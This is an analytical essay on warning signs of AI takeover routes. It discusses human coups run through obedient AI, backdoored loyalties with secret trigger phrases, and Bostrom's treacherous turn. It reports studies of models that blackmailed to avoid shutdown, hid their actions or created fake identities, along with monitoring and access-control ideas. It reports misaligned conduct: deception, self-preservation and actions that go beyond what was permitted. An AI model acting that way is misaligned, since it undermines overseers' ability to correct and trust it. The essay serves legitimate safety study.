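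People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. If AI did those jobs, a coup would need far fewer willing people. The signs would mostly concern who gives AI its orders:

- One person can change the instructions of AI systems that an army or government relies on, without anyone else's approval.
- Some users' orders no longer appear in the logs.
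- A company keeps its most capable model for a few insiders, and outsiders don't know what it can do.
- An AI carries out an illegal order when the order comes from its owner's leadership.

Auditors could test for the last of these by giving the AI such an order. But the test might miss a hidden loyalty that developers had trained the AI to reveal only in response to a secret phrase.

Some of these signs conflict with the signs of a rogue AI. Suppose the head of the data-centre company tells an agent to erase the record of what it did last night, and the agent refuses. On a list of signs of rogue AI, the refusal would count as disobedience, even though it protects everyone else. A useful record would therefore include who gave the order and whether they had the authority to do so. Secrecy causes a similar conflict, because limiting a powerful model to a few trusted staff makes it harder to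 steal but also makes it easier for those staff to misuse.

### An AI that waits

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", a route that might give no sign until it was too late. An AI with hostile goals understands that people will retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaves, so it cooperates while it is weak and gets better at cooperating as it becomes more intelligent. It acts on those goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it.

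If he is right, years of good behaviour are poor evidence of safety, because a model waiting until it could take over would look much like a safe one. The post *Alignment will happen by default* argues that current models show much less misalignment than the classic theory would predict. It says the biggest objection to this argument is that these models aren't yet capable of taking over.

The usual reply is that between harmless AIs and flawless liars, there should be systems capable enough to try deceiving people but not to get away with it. Suppose five models in a row are at this stage, and each independently has a 30% chance of getting caught. The chance of catching at least one is 83%, but it falls to 30% if AI improves so quickly that only one model is ever at this stage. Rapid progress therefore makes a treacherous turn without warning more plausible. So does anything that makes the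 models tend to be caught or missed together, such as testing them all with the same method.

The events of 2026 fit the reply fairly well. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages behind, and a software maintainer saw through the fake identities that an agent created during the UK tests. Anthropic reported seeing Claude Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and said that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. The company judged that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate Anthropic's evidence about it. These events are roughly what clumsy deception would look like, although reckless systems with no long-term plan could have done the same things. The cases people caught also can't show how many they missed.

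What people do after they catch a model misbehaving also matters. They may simply train it to stop, as companies do in Holden Karnofsky's story on his blog, Cold Takes.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead people even if no AI is planning anything. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Developers can reduce this risk by never training on some of their tests, and by treating a fault as fixed only when results on those tests also improve.

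A warning system that monitored only AI behavior would therefore fail to detect a treacherous turn, but some other kinds might work. In *AI 2027*, researchers find evidence against Agent-4 by reading signals inside the model, which may be harder for an AI to fake than good behavior. Even an AI that behaved perfectly would need access to power supplies, money or weapons before it could use them, and people can keep track of the access they give it.

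### Whether takeover stories draw attention away

Some critics think stories of AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third group read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing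 style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read. One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop.

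The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop worrying about present harms. They can't show what years of such stories do, and they didn't measure where money and working time go. Even when people worry about two problems at once, a safety team has to divide its hours between them.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that these narratives affect how institutions allocate resources. It says that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That figure doesn't show how the funder would otherwise have used the money, which might have gone to work on biased hiring software or to something unrelated to AI. To measure how much takeover stories distract from other problems, researchers would need to compare similar funders or newsrooms before and after such a story became prominent.

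A more useful question for early warning is whether one takeover story draws effort away from other routes to takeover. An expert quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies". The expert was discussing public debate, but the same could be true of monitoring. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same budget and mixed set of incidents, and having only some of them read a story about a rogue AI first. They could then compare how many signs of gradual disempowerment or a human coup each team noticed.

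Newspaper coverage gives some reason to expect a difference. Slovic and colleagues report that two American papers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of the frequency of deaths were skewed in much the same way as the coverage. This doesn't prove that the coverage misled them, because editors may have been printing what already interested readers.

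### Whether takeover stories teach AI to act them out

Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI turning on people. Some people worry that a model will treat those stories as a description of how it should behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on different text. One model got ordinary web text, and another got similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's, it behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one scenario, taken from *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

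| Training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI therefore seems to affect how models behave. But adding bad examples had much less effect than adding good ones, and no effect in situations that the documents hadn't covered. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI made *fewer* bad choices than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure made the behaviour easier to train away. When the researchers instead added the documents near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

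These results come from small models answering two-option questions, so they may not carry over to a large model working on its own for days. Kutasov and colleagues provide evidence from larger models. They think Claude's blackmail happened mainly because its safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from earlier text, most likely science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

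The AI Futures Project had already responded to this worry in 2025, after readers told it that *AI 2027* might help cause the disaster it described. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than the text used in initial training, and that this difference will grow as companies do more of the later training. It also calls any one story "a drop in the ocean". It adds that if the effect turned out to matter, AI companies could leave such stories out of the training text or add a million stories about good AI, which would be easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the danger.

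A reader objected that a model might act like characters from its pretraining data in situations its later training hadn't covered. Anthropic concluded something close to this a year later, so the first argument now looks overstated. The argument about a single story is better supported, because Tice's team used thousands of invented documents for each situation and still got only a modest increase in bad choices.

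Good stories may not be a complete remedy either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tasks as compatible with good behaviour, because cheating helps developers find faults in their tests. This was meant to keep a model that later learned to cheat from concluding that it was bad in other ways too, but it didn't work. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples didn't stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. What a model learns from documents can evidently be shallow, which limits the harm from bad stories as well as the benefit from good ones.

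Detailed writing about warning signs carries a different risk, because a model trained on it could learn what people are watching for. Tice and colleagues mention that detailed discussion of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when someone is reading that reasoning. But keeping everything secret would prevent other people from checking the pathway. A reasonable compromise is to publish the steps and the kinds of sign, while keeping the exact tests private and out of the training text.

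### Watching several routes at once

The simplest way to avoid depending on one pathway is to write several, as the Centre for Future Generations did with its five scenarios. Each pathway needs its own signs, and each set of signs can produce false alarms. If each route has a 4% chance of producing a false alarm in a given year, and the routes are independent, a team watching five has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that year. The team could demand stronger evidence for every alarm, but then it would miss more real warnings. Watching more routes would also leave less time for each, unless the team's budget increased.

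A team can save some effort by looking for signs that several routes share. It could write the routes along the top of a page and the signs down the side, then mark where each sign would be likely to appear:

| Sign | Rogue AI | Loss of measurement | Institutions stop needing people | Seizure by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of an AI on outside machines | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Gaps between official figures and independent checks | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
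| Wages fall as a share of national income | No | No | Yes | No |
| Orders to AI missing from the logs | Possibly | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody can reverse an AI's decisions in practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last sign is worth watching for even if nobody has thought of the right pathway, because it would probably appear on that one too. Anyone who saw it would still need a more specific sign to decide how to respond. Disconnecting machines might stop an escaped agent, but it wouldn't help a ministry that no longer employs anyone who understands its work. The sign would also appear in many safe worlds, since many organisations already use software that nobody on the staff could replace.

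### Watching how much access AI has

Apollo Research's Loss of Control Playbook examines how much damage would be possible if something went wrong inside an AI, rather than what might go wrong. Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when advanced AI systems have enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help, so that only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be an AI with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction.

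They suggest examining three things, which would look like this in the data-centre example:

- The deployment context is where the AI works and what it is for. Agents that run computers for a hospital need more caution than agents that run a photo library, especially if a failure could spread to other systems.
- Affordances are the means an AI has to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a company bank account. The company should ask whether the agents need each one, and what else they could do with it.
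- Permissions are what the AI may do with those means. An agent that has to read the billing records shouldn't be able to change them.

All three are easier to check than an AI's intentions, and the company already has most of the records. This makes the approach especially useful against a treacherous turn, because even if an AI hides its goals perfectly, the company may still have a list of the systems it can reach. The list isn't foolproof, because an advanced AI might manipulate people into giving it more access, as Stix and her coauthors warn, or find a way in that nobody recorded.

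The main drawback is that a state of vulnerability could last for years without any disaster. Suppose it exists in 95% of worlds heading for a loss of control and 60% of other worlds. Finding it would raise the estimated probability of a loss of control from 5% to only about 8%, while finding that it didn't exist would cut the estimate to about 0.7%. Its presence is therefore a poor warning sign, though its absence would be very reassuring. If the vulnerability has existed since the company first gave its agents full access, finding it also won't help anyone detect a more recent change.

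Stix and colleagues are concerned about "crying wolf", and propose grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as human extinction. This should keep people from mistaking small accidents for catastrophes. It doesn't solve the problem of missed warnings, because the grades apply to events and a state of vulnerability exists before any event.

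Acting on the alarm would also mean losing some of the usefulness that led companies to give AI access, because an agent that needs approval for every change does less work. The authors expect commercial and strategic pressure to keep increasing that access. They think society will very likely face a threat of losing control at some point, since malfunctions could happen even if developers learned to give AI the right goals. This argument is theoretical, and they attach no probability to it.

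The Playbook leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain to place on its scale, and neither of its triggers is a person using obedient AI to seize power. A count of permissions could still help with such a power grab if it also recorded who controls the AI. It would help less with disempowerment, where every permission might look sensible and the problem is that nobody but the AI can do the work any more.

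Good monitoring could make companies more willing to take risks. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees made floods rarer, which encouraged so much building on the flood plain that average yearly damage rose. A company that trusts its monitoring may similarly give its AI agents access that it would once have refused. Anyone who improves the monitoring should therefore also keep counting the permissions that agents are given.
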